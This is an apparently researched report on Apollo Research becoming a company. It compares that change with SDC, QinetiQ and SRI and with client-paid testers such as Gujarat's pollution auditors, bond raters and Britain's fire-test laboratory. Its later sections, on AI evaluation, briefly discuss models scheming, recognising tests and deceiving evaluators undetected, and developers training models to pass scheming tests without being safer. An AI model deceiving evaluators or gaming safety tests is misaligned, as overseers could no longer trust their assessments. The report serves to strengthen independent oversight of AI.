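Apollo has been a company for less than a year, so most of the evidence about the long-term effects of such a change comes from older research institutes. The System Development Corporation (SDC) wrote software for American air defence and became a company in 1969. QinetiQ came out of the British government's defence laboratories in 2001. SRI International left Stanford University in 1970 and stayed nonprofit, but set up companies to sell some of its inventions.

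### Why SDC stopped being a nonprofit

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit think tank, began using computer simulations to train air-defence crews for the US Air Force. It then took on programming SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence network, and the work soon became too large for RAND. In November 1956 RAND turned the division doing this work into a separate nonprofit, the System Development Corporation (SDC). SDC began operating independently in December 1957, according to its own historical overview.

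The Air Force gave SDC contracts without competition because few others could write such programs. Nonprofits like SDC earned a fee instead of a profit and usually spent it on research. But the Air Force wanted SDC to work for no one else and would not guarantee it enough work, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history written by a long-serving SDC employee and published by SDC. In 1961 an Air Force office refused to approve SDC's $28 million budget unless the Air Force could vet all of SDC's research in advance. SDC held out for six months, borrowing money and hiring fewer people, and finally conceded only a slightly lower fee.

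SDC also had trouble when it looked for other customers. In 1963 it bid for an Army contract worth about $30 million, and half a dozen companies complained that a nonprofit was competing unfairly. The Army told SDC it had won, then announced the next day that the contract had gone to TRW, a commercial firm. SDC's president, who had pushed for new customers, resigned that November, and his successor promised not to enter competitive bids.

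In 1966 the Air Force began to require open bidding for its software, so SDC had to compete. Three years later SDC asked to become a company. According to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, SDC said the bidding rule had led it to reconsider its status, while the IRS thought it had been behaving less and less like a nonprofit even before the rule. SDC was losing a protected income, whereas Apollo said it expected more demand than it could meet as a nonprofit.

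### What SDC was worth and who received it

SDC's trustees first tried to sell it to another company and received offers between $10 million and $50 million. By May 1969 the bank Wells Fargo was close to buying it. Then six senior people resigned on the same day to start a data-processing business for King Resources, an oil-prospecting company that had considered buying SDC. Wells Fargo's board rejected the purchase about two weeks later. SDC's president thought the resignations had shown the bank that nothing tied the staff to the company.

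The trustees converted SDC on their own that July. The old nonprofit renamed itself the System Development Foundation and transferred its business to a new for-profit SDC in exchange for shares. Employees could eventually receive up to 20% of the company through stock options, but the trustees could not own any. Because government contracts had built the business, the foundation promised the US Treasury $4 million, half of what SDC was worth on paper. Once it had sold its shares, it would give the rest away for science, education and charity.

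Estimates of what those shares were worth varied widely. SDC's accounts implied $8 million. A group of investors led by the bank Lehman Brothers offered $6.25 million for a quarter of the company, with an option to buy another fifth for $8 million, which implied a total of $25–40 million. Fifteen rival software firms called this far too low and pointed to a comparable company that the stock market valued at $250 million. Baum notes that computer shares fell steeply within six months, which supports SDC's view that the market was inflated. Still, the highest figure was about 30 times the lowest, even though SDC had 13 years of contracts and $61 million in annual revenue, which was far more information than Apollo's valuer had.

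California's attorney general objected to Lehman Brothers for another reason. The firm had advised SDC to become a company while working as its consultant, and now stood to profit from that advice as an investor. According to Baum, the parties dropped the deal at the end of 1969, but Stanford University Libraries date it a decade later.

The foundation then spent 11 years trying to sell its shares. It planned public offerings in 1972, 1973 and 1976, but called off each one because the market was poor. The Treasury grew uneasy because the foundation had made no grants, and the IRS again questioned whether SDC had deserved its tax exemption in its last years as a nonprofit. In 1974 the trustees gave 50,000 shares each to Caltech, RAND, Stanford and the University of California at Berkeley to prove that they meant to give the money away. The shares paid almost no dividends, and the recipients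 could not sell them on the open market. Stanford funded the research itself, and the others waited for a buyer.

That buyer was Burroughs, a computer manufacturer, which bought a controlling interest in SDC in December 1980. The sale added more than $60 million to the foundation's resources, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982). American prices had more than doubled since the 1969 valuations, so $60 million was worth about $27 million in 1969 money, near the bottom of the range that Lehman's offer had implied. The comparison is rough because the foundation no longer owned all of SDC, but it suggests that a charity that takes shares may wait a long time for little more than it could have had at the start.

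### What the money paid for

The foundation supported research in the fields where the nonprofit SDC had worked. It chose eight areas, including robotics, neuroscience, computational linguistics, new kinds of computer design, and computer music. It gave more than $11 million in the first year and committed $25 million over the next five, according to SNAC's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)*, an entry in a catalogue of archives. The System Development Foundation (1986) also funded Michael Waterman, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, to study methods of finding patterns, mainly in molecular biology.

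The foundation looked for important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere, and sometimes helped researchers rewrite their proposals for government funders instead. Its trustees thought the money would have more effect if they spent it quickly. They stopped encouraging new proposals in 1984 and closed the foundation in June 1988, leaving about $7 million with RAND to see the last projects through.

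The public got research for its money, but most of it came more than a decade after the conversion and was done at universities, not at SDC. The public also got SDC's main findings, research results and programs from the nonprofit years, which SDC placed in the public domain to satisfy its rivals. Apollo's company, by contrast, bought the nonprofit's intellectual property for its own use.

SDC struggled at first. In its last year as a nonprofit, only $2.6 million of its $58 million in orders was new work won in open competition. Its air-defence work, once worth $40 million a year, had shrunk to $5 million by 1971. The company recovered, and by 1981 it had about 4,000 employees and $200 million in revenue. It still did research, but Baum describes most of it as work on networks, security and displays for the kinds of system it sold. In the 1950s its scientists had also studied how people solve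 problems and how children learn in classrooms. A company's own history is unlikely to include much about the research it dropped, so the change may have been greater than Baum suggests.

SDC mostly built systems for the Air Force and did not evaluate other firms' systems, so it depended less on being impartial than an evaluator does. Even so, when the electronics company RCA offered to buy SDC in the late 1960s, managers reported that technical staff opposed working for a computer manufacturer because it would compromise their independence. The trustees sold SDC to a computer manufacturer eleven years after the conversion.

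Outsiders can check much of this because the foundation gave its papers to a library. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993* (1993) lists annual valuations of the company, the foundation's notices to the attorney general, and the closing documents from the Burroughs sale.

### How Britain sold QinetiQ

QinetiQ came from the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which did research for the Ministry of Defence and advised it on buying equipment. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998. In 1997 DERA's managers proposed five ways to cope and recommended two: having universities run its laboratories and bringing in private investors. They noted that only private investment would bring the Treasury much more money than leaving DERA alone. The National Audit Office,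 Britain's public spending watchdog, later pointed out in *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) that these managers could gain personally from private investment and that the ministry never checked their case for it. The ministry saw no reason to check because it regarded the choice as a matter of policy.

Britain's Ministry of Defence at first wanted to privatise nearly all of its research agency, DERA, but American defence officials objected to sharing sensitive work with a private company. So in 2001 the ministry kept about a quarter of the staff, who did the most sensitive research, in a new government laboratory. The rest of DERA became the company QinetiQ.

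In 2002 the ministry looked for an investor to develop QinetiQ before selling shares to the public. Seven bidders valued the business at £450–600 million, including its debts. The ministry shortlisted four, but after they had examined the business more closely, only two made final bids that met the ministry's terms. The ministry found one of these unacceptable because it carried so many conditions. The other, from the American investment firm Carlyle, valued QinetiQ at £374 million. But the ministry had not yet settled QinetiQ's pension deficit or the terms of a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, for QinetiQ to run the ministry's test ranges. With no active competitor left, Carlyle negotiated the valuation down to £319 million. Consultants hired by the National Audit Office later estimated that the business had been worth between £341 million and £513 million at the time, and noted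 that Carlyle had given no value to future income from QinetiQ's intellectual property. The ministry dismissed such estimates as theoretical and said that only a real offer could show what the business was worth.

### What the managers made

QinetiQ's staff and Carlyle together bought 37.5% of the company in a deal that valued all its shares at £125 million. When QinetiQ joined the stock market three years later, in February 2006, its shares were worth £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money. The top ten managers had invested £537,250, and their shares were worth £107 million, or about £200 for every £1. The ministry, Carlyle and the staff who had invested alongside them each had about £9 for every £1.

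The difference came from the kinds of share they held. For every £10 that the ministry, Carlyle or an ordinary employee invested, £9 went into preference shares, which paid a fixed 9% a year, and £1 went into ordinary shares, which received all the growth beyond that. The ten managers put everything into ordinary shares. They also received extra ordinary shares when the investment passed three and then four times its original value, which raised their holding from 3.9% to 9.2% of the total. On the National Audit Office's figures, the managers would have had about £46 million even without the extra shares.

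The ministry approved this scheme without seeking specialist advice. It had modelled growth of up to five times, which would have made the chief executive £10 million. His shares turned out to be worth £26 million. The National Audit Office thought smaller rewards would have produced similar growth, but the ministry and QinetiQ disagreed.

Taxpayers also did well. By October 2007 the ministry had received £576 million after costs and still owned shares worth £235 million. Taxpayers could have received about £90 million more, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*. ITPro's *Qinetiq deal cost taxpayers £100 million* reported that the committee's chairman compared the ministry to "an innocent at a table of cardsharps". The committee also published figures for a less generous deal in which the top ten would have invested half as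 much. Their shares would still have been worth £49 million, more than 180 times their investment.

The ministry's best protection was keeping most of the company. The National Audit Office estimated that the price cuts Carlyle negotiated after becoming the preferred bidder cost taxpayers about £21 million. The shares the ministry kept were worth £690 million when QinetiQ went public. SDC's foundation also kept shares, but it waited 11 years for a much smaller gain, so a seller that keeps shares still needs a growing company and a good market.

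It is harder to tell what happened to QinetiQ's research. Nearly all of the company's revenue growth came from American companies it bought. The division that turned old defence research into products had sales of only £12 million in 2007 and lost £6.9 million. The ministry had not finished working out how to measure research results, so the National Audit Office could not say whether the ministry was getting better or cheaper work than before.

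### Advising the ministry while selling to its suppliers

QinetiQ still advised the ministry on what equipment to buy and tested it, but could now also work for the companies that wanted to sell it. If, for example, one QinetiQ team was helping the ministry choose a radar and another wanted to help a bidder design one, QinetiQ had to report the conflict to the ministry and propose a "firewall", usually separate teams with separate computer and filing systems. If that was not enough and the ministry had no other source of independent advice, the ministry could make QinetiQ withdraw from the commercial work.

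QinetiQ reported more than 310 possible conflicts of interest in its first five years. The Ministry of Defence required a firewall in 43% of them and saw no real conflict in 36%, and QinetiQ gave up the commercial work in the other 21%. The National Audit Office concluded that the system appeared to be working. However, a committee of QinetiQ's board oversaw the firewalls, with an observer from the ministry, and nobody else independently checked that they worked. The auditors also expected the system to come under more strain after April 2008, when QinetiQ could begin bidding for manufacturing work.

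Defence companies were also worried because QinetiQ was about to become their competitor and had their designs in its files. They had shared these designs freely with DERA when it was part of the government, often without keeping good records. DERA and the ministry sorted through some 148,000 records to decide what QinetiQ could keep. It could keep industry's designs only if it needed them for its current work for the ministry. The companies received lists of what had happened to their material, but the descriptions were often too vague to check. Apollo has a similar problem on a smaller scale with what it learned from testing its competitors' monitors.

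The ministry also overlooked a conflict of interest on QinetiQ's board. Employees did not buy all the shares offered to them, so QinetiQ offered the rest to senior managers and its non-executive directors, whose job was to protect shareholders' interests. Two of these directors invested £100,000 between them and made more than £800,000. The ministry saw no problem because the sale was almost complete by then, but the National Audit Office recommended that governments never allow this again. SDC's rule against trustees owning shares was simpler and safer. Apollo could adopt it for its mission directors, which would define their independence more clearly.

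### SRI and the use of spin-outs

SRI International began as the Stanford Research Institute. It separated from the university in 1970 because students had protested against its military research, not because it wanted to raise capital. SRI stayed nonprofit and never sold shares in itself, but it could put an invention that seemed likely to sell into a separate company and let investors pay to develop it. One of these companies was Siri, which made the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010.

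Under this arrangement, the investors and founders of a spin-out can get rich, but the institute's other researchers still work for an organisation with no shareholders. The institute can spend its share of the gains on long-term research, but it can't count on this money because few spin-outs are bought by a company like Apple. Its advice can remain fairly impartial as long as it doesn't own part of a company that its clients might buy from.

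Apollo could have followed SRI by putting Watcher into a separate company and leaving its evaluators in the charity. OpenAI would then have had less reason to fear that its secrets might reach the team building a competing monitor. But the evaluators would have had to keep raising donations. The two organisations would also have shared less of what they learned, which would have weakened Hobbhahn's case for safety products.

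### Where the comparison with AI safety groups fails

| Organisation | Became a company | Staff around that time | Age | Main funder of its earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 1969 | About 3,200 | Nearly 13 years | US Air Force |
| QinetiQ | 2001 | About 9,000 | Formed from much older laboratories | Ministry of Defence |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | 37 | Under three years | Donors |

A group's size matters most when it handles conflicts of interest. QinetiQ had enough people to put separate teams on either side of more than 100 firewalls. Apollo's chief executive leads its monitoring work, and a firewall would do little if he could see both sides of it. A group this small could still copy the simplest part of QinetiQ's system by keeping a register of every possible conflict and what it did about each one. It could also publish the totals, as the National Audit Office did for QinetiQ.

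Governments also had much more bargaining power over SDC and QinetiQ than donors had over Apollo. The British government owned DERA outright and kept a special share in QinetiQ that let it block deals against Britain's defence interests. The US government never owned SDC, but it was SDC's main customer and could question its tax exemption. That pressure led to the $4 million for the Treasury and the release of SDC's research. Apollo's donors had neither ownership nor contracts to bargain with. The AI developers Apollo tests have that kind of power as its customers, but they have little reason to use it to protect the public's interest in Apollo's research.

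SDC and QinetiQ took over businesses that taxpayers had spent many years building, so a low price could transfer a lot of public value to private owners. This is less of a concern with Apollo, because donors had funded it for less than three years and AI changes so fast that much of its early work may soon be out of date. If Watcher succeeds, most of its value will probably come from work that investors paid for.

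QinetiQ is the closest to Apollo in that it also had to judge other companies' products. But the ministry that paid for QinetiQ's advice was also buying the equipment. A manufacturer whose radar failed a test could complain but could not replace QinetiQ with a more lenient tester, whereas OpenAI can choose who tests its next model. QinetiQ's fairly good record therefore shows that a company can separate its advice from its sales when the customer wants the truth, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the customer is the company whose product might fail.

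## What happened when testers and raters were paid by those they judged

OpenAI chooses the outside groups that test its unreleased models and offers to pay them. Many older industries work the same way. Factories hire the people who measure their pollution, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debts, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that test whether their products burn. The evidence about how these arrangements turned out is much better than the evidence about AI evaluation, which is only a few years old.

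### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required the state's more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

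The court included rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

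In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

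Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low ones. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

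Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Staff at an AI evaluator may be far more committed to their work than typical pollution auditors, but this result is a good reason not to rely on their commitment alone.

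The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers made all the changes together. They argue that each change needed the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the work would be tempted to skip it. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that rewarding accuracy helped separately in the second year. METR's refusal of developers' fees resembles only one of these changes, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar improvement from it alone.

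### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who used its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the borrowers it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970, as Jiang and colleagues explained in a 2011 summary of their research.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to study the effect of the change, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. A recession that made a borrower riskier should have lowered both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain a change in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

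S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect higher fees or because the borrower was weaker. If AI evaluators behave similarly, they will probably report honestly on most models but be lenient toward a borderline model from their largest client. Someone checking an evaluator's work would therefore learn most from a few reports on such models.

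This study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment, but S&P chose when to make the change and may have changed other things at the same time. The higher ratings also weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, compared firms' ratings with their later defaults. Firms that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but they were no less likely to default. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency. Investors paid less for these firms' bonds, which suggests they had partly noticed.

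A long relationship can distort a rating even if the agency is trying to be fair, because the client learns what the agency looks for. Most of Apollo's recent system-card evaluations have been for OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff have had many chances to learn how Apollo tests for scheming. They could end up training models that do well on those tests without being any safer.

Who owns a rater may also matter. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long the investor had held it. This could have happened without either investor asking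 for favourable ratings, since Moody's staff could look up what their largest shareholders owned. Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company pushed them to focus on revenue and market share after it went public.

The Moody's result comes from a working paper about a much larger company, but it is a good reason for Apollo to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to investors who also own part of an AI developer. Apollo could ask its investors to declare these holdings, and it could publish them with its evaluations.

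### Fire tests at the Building Research Establishment

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a British government agency until the government privatised it in 1997. It continued to advise the government on fire safety under contract while selling fire tests to manufacturers of building products. A charity owns BRE, so no outside investors were pressing it for profits.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The public inquiry concluded that panels with a plastic core were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. It also investigated how manufacturers were able to sell combustible insulation for tall buildings, which led it to examine the Building Research Establishment (BRE).

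BRE had developed the main large-scale test for outside walls, in which a laboratory builds a section of wall and sets fire to it. In February 2014 a wall containing Celotex insulation failed this test. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Phil Clark, who managed the test hall, advised Celotex how to improve the wall for a second attempt, though he denied it. For that attempt, in May, Celotex added magnesium oxide boards. Clark knew about the boards, but neither the test report nor the report classifying the result mentioned them. A builder who relied on those reports would have built a different wall from the one BRE tested.

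BRE also softened a report for another manufacturer, Kingspan. In 2007 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation failed the test disastrously. BRE's staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after they put out the flame that started the fire. Kingspan strongly wanted the report to leave this out, and BRE agreed to write only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria. This was true but concealed the most useful thing BRE had learned. Apollo's rule against misrepresenting its research would need to cover this kind of omission, especially as OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports.

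For many years no other organisation in Britain could carry out this test, so Celotex and Kingspan couldn't threaten to move to a more lenient British laboratory. Such threats are the usual explanation for why client-pays testing goes wrong, but the Inquiry instead blamed BRE's desire to accommodate existing customers and its staff's overfamiliarity with them. Clark had received no training in independence or impartiality and had never discussed with his managers what advice he could give a client. BRE also left the design of each wall to the client and didn't check properly that the wall it burned matched the drawings.

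A manufacturer whose product failed could also change the test wall, pay for another test and advertise the pass. The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator each product's full testing history, and that certificates include copies of all the test results behind them. AI developers could similarly list every outside evaluation they commissioned for a model, including any that they or the evaluator ended early.

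Evaluators often need to advise the companies they test, because a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. BRE's advice was a problem because it helped Celotex pass the same test. Apollo avoided this problem with Anthropic's monitor by holding back some of its attacks for the second test. AI evaluators have an advantage here over BRE, which could not have kept its fire test secret because builders needed to know what the standard required.

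BRE's work for the government had a similar weakness, because the department that paid it to investigate serious fires was also responsible for the building regulations. BRE repeatedly stated in its reports, without a proper basis, that the regulations and guidance were working. The department also told BRE to stick to the services in its contracts and not to volunteer advice on policy. The Inquiry concluded that after privatisation BRE no longer felt it had a duty to give the government robust and independent advice.

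The Inquiry found failures at BRE from before its privatisation in 1997 as well as after, though The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* presents the findings as showing a body "utterly corrupted by commercialisation" after that date. By 1991, when it was still part of the government, BRE knew that small-scale fire tests were a poor guide to how a whole wall would burn, but the Inquiry found no sign that it had told the department. BRE's report on a serious fire in Liverpool that year was also inadequate. Selling tests therefore can't explain every failure, and the private favours for Celotex and Kingspan are better evidence of what commercial work did.

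In a short statement responding to the Inquiry, BRE expressed sympathy for the victims' families, welcomed the report, and promised to review the recommendations and work with the government. The statement did not answer any of the specific findings.

### Who checked the testers

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses the competence of British laboratories that apply for accreditation. UKAS should have noticed BRE's poor record-keeping. But between 2008 and 2016 its assessors watched only one of BRE's large wall tests, in 2016. They also missed that BRE had not been auditing its own work properly for several years.

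UKAS was still too deferential after the fire. In March 2021 it learned from a trade magazine that Kingspan had withdrawn several K15 test reports because the material tested did not represent the product on sale. UKAS sent an assessor to BRE. He found weaknesses in BRE's documents and internal audits, and warned that BRE might lose some or all of its accreditation for these tests if the weaknesses continued. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew that one too and left the criticisms for the next routine assessment.

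Accreditation was voluntary, so a laboratory that found UKAS too strict could do without it. UKAS therefore depended on the cooperation of the organisations it judged, much as AI evaluators do. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if evaluators could leave whenever they disliked the result.

The British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products, made even more basic mistakes. Until December 2013 it let Kingspan dictate the parts of its certificates that described how K15 behaved in a fire. It also certified a fire rating for K15 that no test data supported. The Inquiry thought the underlying problem was that the board had to both attract paying customers and satisfy the people who relied on its certificates. Kingspan and the American manufacturer Arconic both deceived the board, but the Inquiry concluded that more rigorous checks would have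 prevented this.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted the new regulator to assess products and issue certificates itself. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025) accepts all the findings but rejects this part of the proposal, arguing that it would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. A regulator that certified a dangerous product would have to investigate its own mistake. Instead, the government plans to oversee private certifiers more strictly. According to its *Annual Report February 2026* (2026), the government has published a white paper on the reforms and expects to introduce legislation between 2027 and 2029, at least ten years after the fire.

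### UL and the value of a strict tester

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electric lighting. Insurers had reason to want strict tests because they paid for the damage when a building burned down. UL later relied on fees from manufacturers but stayed nonprofit for more than a century.

UL's testing business, UL Solutions, became a listed company in April 2024. Two nonprofits remained separate from it, UL Research Institutes, which studies safety, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards that products have to meet. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares and received the proceeds, and it kept control of the company through shares that carry ten votes each. Apollo's arrangement is nearly the opposite, because its research went into the company.

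Manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test their products, to let them display the UL mark, and to inspect their factories afterwards. The inspectors arrive unannounced, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to submit a good sample and then sell something cheaper, as Kingspan did with K15. Manufacturers pay for this because shops, electrical inspectors and insurers look for the mark. If UL gave the mark to dangerous products, the mark would soon be worth less to all of UL's clients.

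UL also has less freedom to be lenient than BRE had. The standards are public, and rival laboratories test products against the same ones, so a competitor or an injured customer's lawyer can check whether a certified product meets them. America's workplace-safety regulator decides which laboratories may certify many kinds of equipment, and it audits them. But competition lets manufacturers switch laboratories if UL is too strict. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on UL's tests, so UL's good reputation is weaker evidence than the results measured in Gujarat.

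The listing is too recent to show how shareholders will affect UL's work. But it has already given the nonprofit that writes the standards a large financial interest in the company that tests products against them. More complicated standards could bring the company more business, though some manufacturers might give up certification if they found the standards too strict. Anyone founding a similar nonprofit to write AI evaluation standards would need to consider whether it should own shares in an evaluator.

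An AI evaluator might get some of the same protection if businesses refused to use a model without its approval. OpenAI would then want a tester whose approval people believed, so a lenient one would be useless to it. But so far developers have released models without such approval, and most customers can't easily tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. A fire also makes a bad certificate obvious, while a model that successfully deceives people may leave no sign that the evaluator missed anything.

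### Whether someone else should pay

Changing who pays can replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. These investors can prefer an inflated rating to an accurate one, because it lets them earn a risky bond's high interest without setting aside the extra capital.

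Businesses that buy AI could have a similar problem. If an insurer offered a discount to firms that used only models an approved evaluator had passed, those firms would want the most capable model available to pass, and might prefer a lenient evaluator. They would want accurate evaluations only of the risks whose costs they bore themselves.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers works better than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones.

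This shows the agencies put bonds in roughly the right order, but they could still have overrated all of them. Suppose 10% of top-rated bonds default, 20% of those in the next grade, and 40% of those below. The order is right, but an investor who expected only 1% of top-rated bonds to default would have been badly misled. An AI evaluator could mislead people in the same way by correctly reporting that one model is safer than another when neither is safe enough to release.

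With a central pool, as in Gujarat, neither the client nor the user chooses and pays the tester. The researchers raised the money for that pool, so the experiment doesn't show how to fund one permanently. AI developers could pay into a pool in proportion to their spending on computing. If five developers contributed an average of $4 million a year, it would have $20 million a year, and no developer could reduce an evaluator's fee because of a report it disliked. Developers and donors have pooled money in the AI Safety Fund, which gave Apollo a grant for its early work on monitors, but the fund pays for research and doesn't assign evaluators to models.

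Developers would still have some influence over the pool if they could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though it would need a law. Governments could also pay from taxes, but an evaluator might then hesitate to criticise a model that the government used or wanted to promote, much as BRE kept reporting that the government's own guidance was sound.

### How AI evaluation compares

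| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | BRE's wall tests | UL Solutions | AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | Plant | Random draw | Manufacturer, with only one British laboratory available | Manufacturer | Developer, for unreleased models |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Developers, donors or governments |
| Outside check on the tester | Regulator rarely used reports | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | Assessors watched one test in nine years | Government audits | No routine check |
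| Public pass mark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer's power to choose its evaluator is the hardest of these to change. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills, so assigning them at random was easy. AI evaluators are few and specialised, but random assignment needs only two capable groups in each field. If a public body chose at random between Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute before each release, a developer could no longer reward either for leniency by choosing it again.

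A developer could also commit to one evaluator for a fixed period, such as four years, and then have to choose another. During that time the evaluator wouldn't lose the next job by writing a critical report. The period has to end because Mählmann's results suggest that clients gain more from a relationship the longer it lasts. But rotation isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors already had to leave each plant after three years, and nearly a third of their reports were still false.

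Some tests should be easier to repeat for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator. A model's answers vary too, but the second evaluator can run the test many times. It could also reread a sample of the first evaluator's transcripts to check whether the first had described a deceptive answer as a harmless mistake.

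The rate of checking would have to be higher than in Gujarat. If a tester falsifies *n* results and someone independently repeats each with a probability of 20%, the chance of repeating at least one of the false results is:

chance of a check = 1 − 0.8^*n*

If 20% of results are checked at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one of a pollution auditor's ten falsified readings will be checked, but only a 20% chance that an AI evaluator's one softened report in a year will be. Because there are so few frontier models, it would be reasonable to check half of the evaluations, or every one in which the evaluator's largest client had a borderline result.

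Evaluators also have little reason to fear a lawsuit. Their contracts are usually with the developer, so a member of the public harmed by a model would have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. Making it easier to sue could encourage more careful work, but it might also bankrupt a group of 37 people after one honest mistake, or lead it to hedge every conclusion. A safer rule would make evaluators liable only for concealing what they found. That rule would have covered BRE's treatment of the magnesium oxide boards, but not an evaluator that searched competently and missed something.

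There is no agreed level of scheming at which a model fails. Apollo instead compared GPT-5.6 Sol's risk with that of other models, which is useful but can let risk grow gradually. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last and nobody considered that substantial, risk would more than double after eight releases. A fixed limit would prevent this if researchers could agree on how to measure risk.

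A public limit also has dangers. Auditors in Gujarat knew from the limit exactly what number to write down. British officials kept an inadequate fire standard in the building guidance for years, despite warnings, and manufacturers used it to sell dangerous products. An AI standard could become outdated even faster, because models change much more quickly than building materials and can often recognise a test. Evaluators could publish the limit but keep the individual tests secret and replace them regularly.

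Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them. It could punish serious violations with penalties such as cutting off a plant's electricity, and the plants most at risk of penalties reduced their pollution most. If an AI evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the developer can usually still release it. Better rules for choosing and paying evaluators would make such a report more trustworthy, but someone would still need the power to stop the release.
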